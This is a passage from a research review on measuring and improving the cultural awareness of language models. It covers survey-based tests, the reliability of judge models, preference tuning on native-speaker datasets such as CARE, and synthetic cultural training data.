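The scores are also low partly because the annotators searched for questions that chatbots fail. Many of the facts, such as the name of the first king, could be found in an encyclopedia, so the new test is probably no better than *BLEnD* at measuring unwritten common sense.

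### Do survey results survive a change of format?

The World Values Survey and similar polls are useful for measuring value alignment but reveal little about cultural awareness. Branco and colleagues add that people's sense of their own culture is often shared across the social groups that surveys compare. In Portugal, for example, people at every level of education love fado music.

A model can also appear to match a country by accident. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that models' answers for different countries clustered near the middle of almost every scale. A country whose people also answer near the middle looks well represented, even though the model gives much the same answers for every country. The study therefore also considers how far a model's answers for each country differ from the global average.

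Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested whether survey results stay the same when the question format changes in ways that shouldn't matter. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA that people in 15 countries had answered. In some runs they reversed the order of the options, and in others they asked for an option's number instead of its text.

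Changes in format often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. A study that uses only one format could therefore report that a model is close to one country when a different format would have placed it closer to another.

The researchers then told the models to answer as people from each country would. They divided the average distance between the models' and people's answers by the average distance between different countries' answers. The ratio was 6.14 with a prompt adapted from earlier research and 1.94 with a prompt that software had optimised using half of the questions. Both ratios are above 1, so by this measure a population's answers were closer, on average, to those of people in another country than to those of a model told to imitate that population.

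The comparison may be too harsh on models. GlobalOpinionQA records each country's answers as percentages, so the human score is presumably an average, whereas a model picks one option. Suppose a country splits evenly between the second and third of four options, scored evenly from 0 to 1. Its average is 0.5, but the closest single choices are 0.33 and 0.67. A person from that country would miss the average by at least as much. Durmus and colleagues avoided this problem by using the probability a model gave each option, but some companies don't reveal those probabilities.

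Another experiment tested whether a match on one issue predicts a match on others. The models completed a 24-question survey on behalf of 65 countries, and the researchers grouped the countries by their scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism. When they grouped the countries by only a few dimensions, the results resembled the full grouping about as much as expected by chance. The same was true of people's real answers, so a model that matches a country on individualism may not match it on anything else.

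The choice of options can create a preference. An earlier study reported that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues also found unequal ratings when the model had to favour one country over another, but when they added a "no preference" option, the model chose it every time. The model could still be biased, since a model trained to be tactful could choose the neutral option and still favour some countries in its advice.

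Khan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be consistent in narrow cases, and they do not conclude that surveys are useless. They recommend that researchers register their plans in advance and try to overturn their own results. The five models are old, and newer ones may be more stable, but researchers need to vary the format again to show this.

### How well do judge models agree with people?

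Free-text tests most closely resemble how people ordinarily use chatbots. CARE's reference answer to the question about the bride's dress explains that red is traditional, some brides choose white, pink or blue, and many wear both a red Chinese dress and a white Western one. A multiple-choice test might accept "red", but a judge scoring free-text answers can mark down one that presents red as required.

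Guo and colleagues use GPT-4o as the judge. Given the question, a human reference answer and the tested model's answer, it writes a short critique and gives a score from 1 to 10. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 with native speakers' ratings, although it gave the highest and lowest scores more often than people did.

For ArabPref, Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers from 1 to 5 on each of three criteria. They report that its Spearman correlation (which compares rankings) with native speakers is above 0.60. The equivalent figure for CARE is 0.90.

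| Criterion in ArabPref | English | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural appropriateness | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| General quality | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Fluency and grammar | 0.90 | 0.74 |

Part of the gap between the two projects may come from what they measure. CARE's single score combines accuracy, detail and relevance, so it is closer to ArabPref's "general quality" than to its "cultural appropriateness".

The range of answers also matters. Suppose that native speakers' ratings are exactly right and that a judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the quality of the answers has a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the Pearson correlation is

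$$\frac{2.5}{\sqrt{2.5^2 + 1^2}} \approx 0.93$$

If the answers are more alike, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the correlation falls to $1/\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, even though the judge is just as accurate. CARE's answers came from nine models of very different ability, which probably raised its correlation. A judge that can tell a strong model from a weak one may be much less useful for comparing two strong ones.

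A reference answer makes grading easier because the judge only has to compare two texts. A judge that has no information about Chinese funerals can still detect that "it insults the cook" contradicts a reference about funerals. Without the reference, the judge would need accurate information about the custom, and it might accept a mistake that it would also have made. Reward models, which have their own benchmarks, usually have to score answers without a reference.

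References have drawbacks too. Someone has to write one for every question, and the judge may penalise a correct answer that the writer didn't think of, such as a custom from another region.

The judge saw a reference for cultural questions in both projects, so that alone can't explain the gap between them. But CARE's instructions told the human raters to rely on the reference too. The 0.93 therefore shows that GPT-4o and native speakers compare answers with a reference in similar ways, not that GPT-4o could judge those answers from its own knowledge of the culture.

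### Could a judge share the bias it is meant to detect?

Some evidence suggests that a shared cultural bias could affect the judge's scores. In ArabPref, the judge agreed with native speakers least on cultural appropriateness, where such a bias would matter most. The judge's scores also ranked three models in a different order than the multiple-choice test did.

| Model | Judge's score for cultural appropriateness, in English | Multiple-choice accuracy, in English |
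|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.91 out of 5 | 74.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 4.80 out of 5 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 4.75 out of 5 | 80.5% |

The two rankings are exact opposites. Both could be right, because writing a suitable answer and recognising one are different skills, but GPT-4o may also have preferred Claude's style. All three of the judge's scores are so close to the maximum that they could hardly rise if the models improved, whereas the multiple-choice scores still have room to rise.

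CARE's results are more reassuring. When GPT-4o graded its own answers and those of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, it gave DeepSeek the higher average on Chinese questions (9.16 against 8.73) and Japanese ones (8.45 against 8.27). The two were almost level on Arabic questions. These scores would be unlikely if GPT-4o strongly preferred its own answers, although the references may have limited the effect of such a preference.

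High correlations do not rule out bias. A correlation stays the same if the judge gives every answer an extra point, and an average over many questions can hide a consistent error about one region. To find such errors, researchers would need to compare the judge with native speakers separately for each country and type of question.

Repeating the grading doesn't solve this problem either. Liang and colleagues had GPT-4o grade 200 answers three times, and the scores agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.95 out of 1. But a judge that treated *laowai* as an insult every time would be just as consistent.

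The risk is greater when models do almost all the work. In *AlignCultura*, Kashyap, Dras and Naseem (2026) built a test of 1,500 English prompts, sorted by UNESCO's categories of culture. GPT-4.1 wrote the reference answers, a small Llama model decided which to keep, and other models graded the results. The human check they report covered only the topic labels of 100 prompts. Coverage is also uneven. Almost two thirds of the prompts are in two festival categories and theatre, and only one is about opera.

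The test's most useful contribution is its list of ways in which an answer can fail:

- **Stereotyping** makes sweeping claims about a culture.
- **Homogenisation** treats a varied culture as uniform.
- **Over-sanitisation** refuses to answer, or is so vague that the cultural content disappears.
- **Context collapse** applies a norm in the wrong cultural setting.

The list could help a judge explain a low score, but applying it still takes local knowledge. One prompt is about whether alcohol should be served at all family gatherings. The model answer is that practices vary and that hosts should respect people's preferences. This is tactful but doesn't describe any particular culture. ArabPref's preferred answers on alcohol range from strict prohibition in Saudi Arabia to acceptance in most Lebanese restaurants, which would be more useful to a visitor to either country.

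### Good answers that are too much alike

Knowledge tests and judge models usually grade answers one at a time, so they can miss a lack of variety across answers. Wu and Piper (2026) looked for this problem in *Lessons Without Borders*. They collected the morals that people drew from stories, across 14 language-culture combinations, and compared them with morals written by models such as GPT-4o and Gemini.

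The models' morals were close in meaning to people's, and human evaluators preferred them. But the models' morals varied much less between languages and concentrated on a narrower set of widely shared values.

Preference data may therefore fail to preserve cultural differences. Evaluators in each country may have good reason to prefer the model's moral, perhaps because it is better written. A model trained on their choices could then score well in every country while its answers became more alike. Researchers would notice only if they also compared its answers across languages.

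## Does a small set of native judgments improve a model?

Tuning on native judgments has improved most of the models researchers have tried it on, though usually by less than a point on a 10-point scale. The fullest evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tuned four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on CARE. Average scores rose for every model on all three cultures. But their experiments also suggest that much of the gain came from knowledge the models already had, and that some of the gain didn't depend on native judges.

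### Scores before and after tuning

The table gives the models' average scores before and after DPO training on pairs of CARE's best- and worst-rated answers. GPT-4o graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. Each culture's test had 30 questions in each of the five categories.

| Model | Chinese before | Chinese after | Arabic before | Arabic after | Japanese before | Japanese after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
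| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 | 6.90 | 5.33 | 5.85 | 5.09 | 5.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.29 | 7.61 | 4.62 | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.98 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 | 4.89 | 3.30 | 3.87 | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.39 | 2.34 | 2.35 |

Guo and colleagues report an improvement of "up to 29%". That figure comes from Llama's unusually large gain of 1.1 points in Chinese. The average gain across the twelve combinations of model and culture is 0.38 points, or about 9%, and Mistral hardly changed in Chinese or Japanese.

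With only 150 questions per culture, some of the smaller gains could be due to chance. If the effect of tuning varies across questions with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, the average change has a standard error of $2.5/\sqrt{150} \approx 0.20$, so a gain must be about 0.4 points before it is unlikely to be chance. Six of the twelve gains are smaller than that. However, all twelve are positive, which would be unlikely if tuning had no effect.

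Guo and colleagues also tried KTO and SimPO on the same data and concluded that the three methods work about equally well. They report that tuning on CARE did not harm the models' general abilities.

### Which kinds of question improved most?

Averaging the published scores by category, over all four models and three cultures, shows where the gains came from.

| Category | Average before tuning | Average change |
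|---|---|---|
| Commonsense | 4.47 | +0.58 |
| Opinion | 5.24 | +0.51 |
| Social norms | 4.58 | +0.38 |
| Entities | 3.71 | +0.29 |
| Literacy | 2.91 | +0.17 |

Only about a sixth of CARE's training questions concern norms or commonsense, yet performance improved more in both categories than in entities and literacy. The gains therefore did not simply follow the amount of training data in each category.

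A likely reason is that the test questions were new to the models. A pair about where Jiafanjiu comes from can teach a model that the answer is Zhejiang, but not where any other drink comes from. Habits such as giving a specific local explanation or mentioning that customs vary can carry over to new questions. They help with a question about whether Chinese people like stinky tofu, but do little for a proverb the model has never seen explained.

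Preference tuning also works by changing the probabilities of answers the model could already give. Suppose tuning multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 7.4. A model that gave the correct answer 20% of the time would then give it 65% of the time. A model that gave it 0.01% of the time would give it only 0.07% of the time, and a user would see no difference.

Scores fell in nine of the 60 combinations of model, culture and category. Six of these drops were in entities or literacy. For example, Mistral's score for Chinese entities fell from 3.03 to 2.43. Tuning may have made some models more likely to give detailed explanations without teaching them the correct ones.

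### Do models that know least gain least?

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning strengthens models that already know something about a culture but does not fix serious gaps. They cite Mistral's results on Chinese entities and literacy, and Qwen's score for Arabic entities, which fell from 4.65 to 4.55. They attribute the small gains for Japanese to the models' limited exposure to Japanese culture.

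The categories fit this conclusion, because the two with the lowest starting scores gained the least. The overall averages fit it less well. Across the twelve combinations of model and culture, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1, and it becomes negative without Mistral. Llama and Mistral had similar starting scores in Chinese, at 3.78 and 3.53, but Llama gained 1.1 points and Mistral 0.08.

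Starting scores are an imperfect measure of knowledge. A model may score badly because it lacks the fact, writes poor Chinese, or knows the fact but answers vaguely. Llama may have had more unexpressed knowledge of China than Mistral. To test the explanation, researchers would need to measure each model's knowledge separately, for instance with multiple-choice questions, and check whether this knowledge predicts the gain.

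Among larger models from the same families, Qwen2.5-72B scored 8.61 in Chinese, 7.04 in Arabic and 6.55 in Japanese without tuning on CARE. Its Japanese score was 2.8 points higher than the untuned 7B model's, whereas tuning raised the 7B model's score by 0.2. Gemma was an exception in Chinese, where the tuned 9B model almost matched the untuned 27B model (6.90 against 6.97).

If tuning mostly draws out existing knowledge, preference pairs will help least in regions with little pretraining text. Sahu and colleagues similarly argue that most work on cultural alignment assumes a model already has the knowledge and only needs help expressing it. They found that adding languages to a training collection kept increasing the number of places it covered, but the share of cultural content soon stopped rising. They recommend adding more cultural material to the training data.

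Some cultural knowledge is hard to find online even for well-documented countries. Guo and colleagues searched Google for CARE's test questions and had GPT-4o grade the main text of the top ten pages, keeping the best score for each question. For China, the best pages averaged 6.5 for literacy and 5.6 for entities, but only 2.9 for commonsense and 2.7 for norms. GPT-4o itself scored 9.0 for commonsense and 8.7 for norms. Models probably learn such knowledge from many indirect mentions, such as travellers' complaints and scenes in novels. Languages with little text online have fewer such mentions.

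For such a region, it would be sensible to add local text first, through further pretraining or by letting the model look things up, and then collect preference pairs. Small sets of pairs can still help where a model has some knowledge, as Llama's Arabic gain from a starting score of 3.3 suggests.

### More pairs, other model sizes and other tests

To see how much data is necessary, Guo and colleagues tuned models on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of CARE's Chinese pairs. They used four sizes of Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two sizes of Gemma2, with 2 and 9 billion. A quarter of the pairs, about 380, was enough for some improvement, especially in the smaller models, and scores continued to rise with more pairs.

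They also tested whether the tuned models did better on questions from outside CARE, using short-answer questions from *BLEnD* in Chinese and Arabic and multiple-choice exam questions from *INCLUDE* in all three languages.

| Language | Comparisons | Range of changes in accuracy (percentage points) | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 8 | +0.2 to +4.3 | +1.7 |
| Japanese | 4 | +0.2 to +1.2 | +0.6 |
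| Arabic | 8 | −6.1 to +1.8 | −0.5 |

Every Chinese and Japanese result improved, including those on exam questions, where style can't sway a judge. This is good evidence that the models did not just learn the style of CARE's reference answers. But three of the eight Arabic results fell, and Guo and colleagues name the Arabic part of *INCLUDE* as the exception to the general improvement. Arabic also had the fewest training pairs and the fewest annotators, but with one dataset per language it's impossible to tell whether either caused the falls.

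### Imitation and prompting as alternatives

Guo and colleagues also used CARE's reference answers for SFT on the same models. Scores fell in seven of the twelve combinations, by as much as 1.9 points for Qwen in Chinese. Gemma's score fell by 1.6 points in Japanese.

SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, usually did slightly worse than SFT on CARE, so CARE's content was probably not the problem. All four models had already been extensively tuned as chatbots. Training them to imitate new answers may have overwritten some of what they had learned, whereas DPO penalises drift from the earlier model. However, Liang and colleagues got their best results for Jais, an Arabic-focused model, with SFT on ArabPref and CARE together, so SFT isn't always harmful.

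The SFT result shows that the form of training matters, but it doesn't isolate the value of native judgments. Models wrote most of the preferred answers in the DPO pairs, and SFT used different reference answers. To isolate the effect of comparison, researchers would have to run SFT on the same answers that DPO treats as preferred.

Prompting is an alternative to tuning that needs no training data. Guo and colleagues tried two prompts, one asking the model to reason step by step before answering and one giving it a role to play. In five of the twelve combinations, the untuned model with the better of these prompts scored higher than the tuned model without them. In Chinese, for example, untuned Qwen scored 7.94 with the role-play prompt, compared with 7.61 after tuning. Untuned Mistral scored 4.37 with the step-by-step prompt, compared with 3.61 after tuning.

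Choosing the better of two prompts after seeing the results somewhat favours prompting. But the prompts contain no facts about Chinese weddings or proverbs, so these results are further evidence that the models had knowledge they did not normally use. Tuning can also help when a model is prompted. With each prompt, the tuned model beat the untuned one in nine of the twelve combinations.

### Do general preference data work as well?

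To test whether the cultural content of the pairs matters, Guo and colleagues also tuned the models on translated versions of two English datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca. Both are synthetic and cover helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. The researchers describe these datasets as 3 to 17 times larger than CARE, but this is true only for Arabic and Japanese, not for Chinese.

| Dataset | Arabic pairs | Chinese pairs | Japanese pairs |
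|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 644 | 1,513 | 757 |
| UltraFeedback | 2,000 | 1,700 | – |
| OpenOrca | 2,100 | 2,000 | 12,900 |

CARE produced higher scores than OpenOrca in all twelve combinations and higher scores than UltraFeedback in seven of eight. The exception was Llama in Arabic, which scored 3.880 after UltraFeedback and 3.867 after CARE. This difference totals about 2 points over 150 questions, so the two were effectively equal.

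The next table shows each method's average effect across the four models. It includes MAPO, which uses CARE's questions but not its human ratings.

| Training | Arabic | Chinese | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on CARE | +0.45 | +0.48 | +0.22 |
| KTO on CARE | +0.61 | +0.36 | +0.32 |
| SimPO on CARE | +0.38 | +0.35 | +0.02 |
| MAPO on CARE's questions | +0.41 | +0.30 | +0.09 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback | +0.34 | +0.08 | – |
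| DPO on OpenOrca | +0.15 | −0.17 | −0.21 |
| SFT on CARE | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| SFT on Alpaca | −0.20 | −0.94 | −0.72 |

The differences between DPO, KTO and SimPO give a rough idea of how much a result can change when the data stay the same. In Chinese, training on CARE gained at least 0.35 points with all three methods, while training on UltraFeedback gained 0.08 with slightly more pairs, so CARE's advantage in Chinese is convincing. In Arabic, training on UltraFeedback achieved three quarters of the gain that CARE did with DPO, and the 0.11-point gap is smaller than the one between DPO and KTO on CARE.

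One explanation for the Arabic result is that UltraFeedback had three times as many pairs. Another is that the models' Arabic answers had faults that any reasonable preference data would reduce, such as incomplete sentences or replies that missed the question. The Japanese results are evidence against quantity as a general explanation, because training on nearly 13,000 OpenOrca pairs lowered the scores of all four models.

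UltraFeedback also contains cultural prompts. Sahu and colleagues found that they make up 18% of the original dataset. If the translated selection had the same share, about 360 of the 2,000 Arabic pairs would be cultural, though few would concern Arab countries.

### What happens with pairs about other countries?

Some of CARE's questions in each language are about foreign countries, and Guo and colleagues used these to test whether the culture in the question matters. They tuned Llama on 675 Chinese-language pairs about China, the same number about other countries, or an even mix of the two. They did the same in Arabic with 547 pairs. The table gives the scores for questions about local and foreign cultures.

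| Pairs used for tuning | Chinese: local questions | Chinese: foreign questions | Arabic: local questions | Arabic: foreign questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local culture only | 4.87 | 4.70 | 3.51 | 3.40 |
| Foreign cultures only | 4.69 | 4.85 | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Half and half | 4.94 | 4.87 | 3.54 | 3.12 |

Replacing foreign pairs with native ones raised the local scores from 4.69 to 4.87 and from 2.98 to 3.51. Guo and colleagues describe the native pairs as an addition, but the total number of pairs was the same in each run. Mixing native and foreign pairs beat native pairs alone by only 0.07 points in Chinese and 0.03 in Arabic. Guo and colleagues emphasise that the mixture gave the best local scores, but these differences are too small to support a recommendation to mix cultures.

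Before tuning, Llama scored 3.78 on CARE's Chinese questions. If the test questions were the same, tuning on pairs about other countries raised its score on China by 0.9 points, more than four fifths of the gain from pairs about China. A preference pair about German customs contains no information about Chinese ones. Most of Llama's large gain on China must then have come from something the two sets share, such as the language, the kind of question or the contrast between a good and a bad explanation.

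In Arabic, tuning on foreign pairs lowered Llama's local score from 3.30 to 2.98. The model tuned on foreign pairs also had the worst score on foreign questions, 0.7 points below the model tuned only on Arab culture. The first result makes the local content appear essential, but cultural content alone does not explain the second, because training on foreign questions should have helped with foreign questions. The foreign pairs in Arabic may have been of lower quality, or the results may vary a lot between training runs.

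### MAPO: preferences without human judges

*MAPO* (2024) introduced a method for improving a model's reasoning in languages it handles less well. The method assumes that reasoning doesn't depend on language and that the model reasons best in its dominant language, usually English. It ranks answers in other languages by how closely they match the model's English answer.

The method has four steps:

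1. The model answers a question in English and writes several answers to the same question in the other language.
2. A separate translation model takes each of these answers as input and calculates how likely it would be to translate it into the English answer. It only scores the existing English text and writes nothing itself.
3. This probability becomes the answer's alignment score. In any two answers, the one with the higher score is the preferred one.
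4. The model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO, or uses the scores directly as rewards in reinforcement learning.

With $n$ answers there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give six. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025) describes the second step in the opposite direction, with the translation model scoring the foreign-language answer given the English one. Neither version uses human judgments.

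Agreement with the English answer is a reasonable sign of quality in mathematics, but a riskier one for culture. Suppose a model answers the chopsticks question in Chinese several times, and some answers correctly mention funerals while others wrongly mention an insult to the cook. MAPO will reward whichever Chinese answers agree with the model's English answer, so if the English answer mentions the insult, MAPO will train the model to make that mistake in Chinese too.

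MAPO nevertheless worked fairly well on CARE's questions. It beat DPO trained on the human ratings in three of the twelve combinations of model and language. Llama scored 4.11 with MAPO and 3.87 with DPO in Arabic, and 3.29 and 3.11 in Japanese. For Qwen in Chinese, the difference was negligible, at 7.64 and 7.61. Gemma in Chinese, and Qwen and Mistral in Japanese, scored lower after MAPO than before tuning.

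These results strengthen the view that tuning draws out existing knowledge. MAPO adds almost no information about a culture beyond what the translation model supplies, so its gains must come mainly from what the model can already produce in its stronger language. Guo and colleagues interpret the results the same way. Llama may have benefited most because its English was much better than its Arabic or Japanese.

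### Are the questions or the human labels responsible?

CARE differs from UltraFeedback mainly in that its questions are about culture and people judged its answers. Separating the effects of these two differences would require four kinds of training data. The table shows which of the four Guo and colleagues tested, with the average change across the four models in Arabic and Chinese, the two languages for which all the tested datasets are available.

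| | People judged the answers | No person judged the answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Questions about culture** | CARE with DPO: +0.46 | MAPO on CARE's questions: +0.36 |
| **General questions** | Not tested | UltraFeedback: +0.21; OpenOrca: −0.01 |

Guo and colleagues show that CARE is better than two translated synthetic datasets. They draw the broader conclusion that culture-specific human preferences help more than general human preferences, but their experiments include no general human preferences.

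Taken at face value, the other three cells suggest that the questions matter at least as much as the human labels. Without human ratings, questions about culture did 0.15 points better than UltraFeedback and 0.37 better than OpenOrca. Among the questions about culture, human ratings did only 0.10 points better than MAPO.

But both comparisons change more than one thing. MAPO trains a model on its own answers, while CARE's pairs use answers from nine models, several much stronger than the model being trained. The UltraFeedback and OpenOrca data are translated, so clumsy translation could have lowered their results regardless of their subject matter. The number of pairs also differs.

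Strong models' answers could explain part of CARE's advantage. In many pairs, the preferred answer probably came from a large model and the rejected one from a small model. DPO would then train a small model to answer more like GPT-4o or Mistral-Large, and that contrast could be created without native judges by always preferring the larger model's answer. GPT-4o also judged the trained models' answers, and may have slightly favoured those in its own style.

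Existing data would allow two better tests. The first could fill the empty cell with HelpSteer3, which has about 2,400 Chinese comparisons on general subjects, judged by fluent speakers. That is enough to match the number of Chinese pairs in CARE. The second could isolate the value of native judges by having a model rate the same nine answers to each CARE question and then training on its choices. Because the questions, answers and number of pairs would be identical, any difference in the results would come from the labels.

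### Have researchers repeated the result on newer models?

The four models that Guo and colleagues tuned date from 2024 or earlier, and the closest follow-ups use models of similar age. In July 2026, Agarwal and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B for their main experiments, with synthetic pairs. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues retrained three models on CARE's Arabic pairs as a comparison for ArabPref. These were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, which Guo and colleagues had also tuned, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Jais. After DPO, the score for cultural appropriateness in Arabic rose by 0.11 points out of 5 for Llama and 0.32 for Qwen, but fell by 0.04 for Jais. All three changes were statistically significant.

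Tuning could help newer models either more or less than older ones. Newer models have more knowledge for tuning to draw out, but they also express it more readily without tuning. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the commercial models DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Sonnet 4, without extra cultural tuning, each scored higher for cultural appropriateness than every small model that had received it.

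## Can synthetic data stand in for human judgments?

Recruiting people from every culture to compare answers is slow and costly, so many researchers have models write the training data instead. This synthetic data has raised scores on most tests of cultural awareness, sometimes by more than CARE's ratings from native speakers did. But when Liang and colleagues trained one model on similar amounts of synthetic and CARE data, CARE's pairs worked better in Arabic. People have also seldom checked whether the synthetic examples are true.

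All of these methods use material from people, such as survey answers, social media posts, encyclopedia articles or travel guides. They differ in how much of that material ends up in the training examples and in whether anyone from the culture looks at the result.

### Expanding survey answers

The best-known early methods, from 2024, start from opinion surveys. *CultureLLM* (Li, Sitaram and colleagues, 2024) uses 50 questions from the World Values Survey, such as whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life. GPT-4 reworded each question in five ways and suggested synonyms to make two versions of each rewording. A filter discarded sentences whose meaning seemed to have changed. This produced 500 new questions per culture, each paired with the answer that people in that culture had given to the original.

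The researchers then used SFT to train a version of GPT-3.5 for each of nine cultures, for about $6 per model. They tested the models mainly on detecting things like offensive language, hate speech and spam in 59 sets of texts in local languages. The tuned models beat GPT-3.5 by 8.1% on average. Scores fell when the researchers used 1,000 generated questions instead of 500, perhaps because the model still had only 50 opinions to learn from, which GPT-4 had just phrased in more ways.

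Some rewordings also changed the meaning. In one published example, making parents "proud" became bringing them "vanity". Fifty people with good English rated how closely 100 rewordings matched the originals, and their average rating was 4.60 out of 5. GPT-4, which had written the rewordings, gave 4.99.

Li, Teney and colleagues (2024), in *CulturePark*, sought more variety by having GPT-3.5 play people from different cultures:

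1. A question from the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys starts a conversation. The prompt includes the answer typical of the target culture.
2. GPT-3.5 plays both Lily, an English speaker, and a partner such as Abdul, who represents Arab culture. The two explain and defend their views.
3. GPT-4 extracts opinions about the target culture from the conversation.
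4. Filters remove opinions that are off topic or contradict the survey answer, and then remove near-duplicates.

About 4,100 survey items became 41,000 training examples for eight cultures. The next table shows average scores for detecting harmful or unwanted texts in four of the languages. A perfect score is 1.

| Data used to tune GPT-3.5 | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
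| None | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| Irrelevant and contradictory opinions removed | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| Near-duplicates also removed | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Filtering helped, but in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese more than half of the gain came before any filtering. In Portuguese, the data made little difference.

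The role-play depends heavily on the survey. Without the survey's typical answer in the prompt, GPT-3.5 gave Abdul opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents. With the answer, it could match the survey, but it still had to invent Abdul's reasons, which no survey had covered.

In one study, 24 people learned about a culture by talking to either a CulturePark model or GPT-4, then took a test on that culture's values. Those who used the CulturePark models scored higher and were more satisfied, and many found GPT-4 vague. But only two people used each model for each culture, and the test was a values questionnaire, which favored models trained on survey answers.

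Surveys can also supply labels for preference pairs. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026) uses the same pairs of contrasting synthetic answers for all populations and labels the preferred answer using existing data on each population's preferences. The same pair can therefore have opposite labels for two countries. The labels are based on people's real opinions, but only on subjects that surveys cover, which seldom include everyday etiquette such as how to greet an uncle.

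### Mining social media, encyclopedias and the web

People's accounts of their own lives cover more of these everyday matters. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024) collected about 12,000 descriptions of cultural practices from TikTok and 11,000 from Reddit for *CultureBank*, and kept differing views of the same practice. A model they fine-tuned on this collection improved on two cultural tasks.

Later projects rely more on reference works. *CultureSynth* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined five library classification systems into 130 topics, which GPT-4 expanded into more than 1,000 keywords per language on average. For each keyword, the system looked up pages in sources such as Wikipedia, extracted facts and wrote questions and answers from them. The resulting 19,360 question-answer pairs cover seven languages and are intended mainly for testing models.

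Two native speakers per language checked 120 of the pairs. They rated 98.8% of the answers as high quality but only 83.9% of the questions as culturally relevant, with a low of 67.3% in Korean. The checkers compared answers with the retrieved reference text, so an answer that repeated a mistake from Wikipedia could still be rated high quality.

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *C-Mining*, wanted to choose topics without relying on people's or models' opinions of what is cultural. They used an encoder, a model that turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Articles about apples have similar numbers whatever their language, and so do articles about mathematics. But few articles in other languages have numbers similar to those of a Chinese article about *jianghu*, the world of wandering heroes in Chinese fiction and history.

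The method first discards Wikipedia entries that are isolated or read like disconnected lists. It then groups the remaining entries from all languages by meaning and keeps groups with at least five entries, more than 80% of them in one language. Qwen3-235B, a large open model, wrote 50,000 questions and answers based on these groups.

Zeng and colleagues also tuned the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on data from earlier projects. The table shows its accuracy on a hard version of CulturalBench and on *BLEnD*.

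| Training data | CulturalBench-Hard | *BLEnD* |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.75% | 77.12% |
| CultureLLM | 38.99% | 74.75% |
| CultureBank | 40.13% | 77.75% |
| C-Mining | 40.78% | 80.94% |

Training on CultureLLM's survey opinions lowered the score on BLEnD, which tests everyday facts. C-Mining's lead over CultureBank on CulturalBench-Hard is about 8 questions out of 1,228, which could easily be chance. Its lead on BLEnD is more convincing because that test has over 50,000 questions.

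The choice of topics mattered more than the quantity of data. When Zeng and colleagues tuned a larger model, Qwen3-32B, on questions about random Wikipedia topics, its *BLEnD* score fell from 82.63% to 81.13%. The score rose to 85.81% when they used C-Mining's topics instead.

Language experts with native-level skills rated how specific the chosen topics were to a culture, but did not check whether the 50,000 answers were true. The researchers estimate that selecting topics from a million entries costs $11.20 with their method, about $1,750 with a commercial model and over $50,000 with people. These figures leave out the cost of writing the examples and having locals check them.

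Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment*, relied even less on people. In their system, CultureManager, GPT-4o sees a few unlabelled examples of a task and writes web searches about a culture. A search tool summarises the pages it finds, and GPT-4o turns the summaries into labelled training examples in the task's format, which no person reviews individually.

Tuning Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 of these examples raised its CulturalBench score from 30.30 to 62.91 out of 100 on questions about Germany, and from 38.30 to 60.71 on questions about South Korea. Tuning on CultureLLM's data gave scores of 59.20 for Germany and 47.71 for South Korea. Part of the advantage over CultureLLM probably comes from practice with the test's true-or-false format, since CultureLLM's examples ask for an answer on a numbered scale.

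A prompt alone sometimes did nearly as well as CultureManager's training. In detecting hate speech and offensive language in Arabic, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters averaged 57.18 after the training, 56.34 with a prompt based on anthropological methods, and 30.97 with neither.

Both CultureManager and CultureLLM worked better with separate training for each culture. A single CultureLLM model for all nine cultures improved on GPT-3.5 by just over 4%, about half as much as the separate models. The same question can have opposite answers in two cultures, and the combined model can use only the prompt to choose between them.

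### How Liang and colleagues built ArabPref

Most of the projects above produce question-answer pairs for SFT. Liang and colleagues designed ArabPref for preference tuning and compared it with CARE. Their comparison tests more directly whether synthetic pairs can replace native judgments.

They began with 200 topics in 16 categories, such as hospitality, food and transport, and people reviewed the list. They assigned each combination of country and topic to either training or testing before generating pairs from travel and etiquette websites and CultureBank.

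Gemini then paraphrased the sources into a preferred and a discouraged behaviour for each combination. For gifts in Egypt, for example, the preferred behaviour is to bring something small, such as pastries or fruit, when visiting a family, and the discouraged one is to arrive empty-handed or with an extravagant gift. Software removed near-duplicates before the translation into Arabic.

ArabPref has 31,060 training pairs, but this figure counts each pair once in English and once in Arabic. There are 15,530 different ones.

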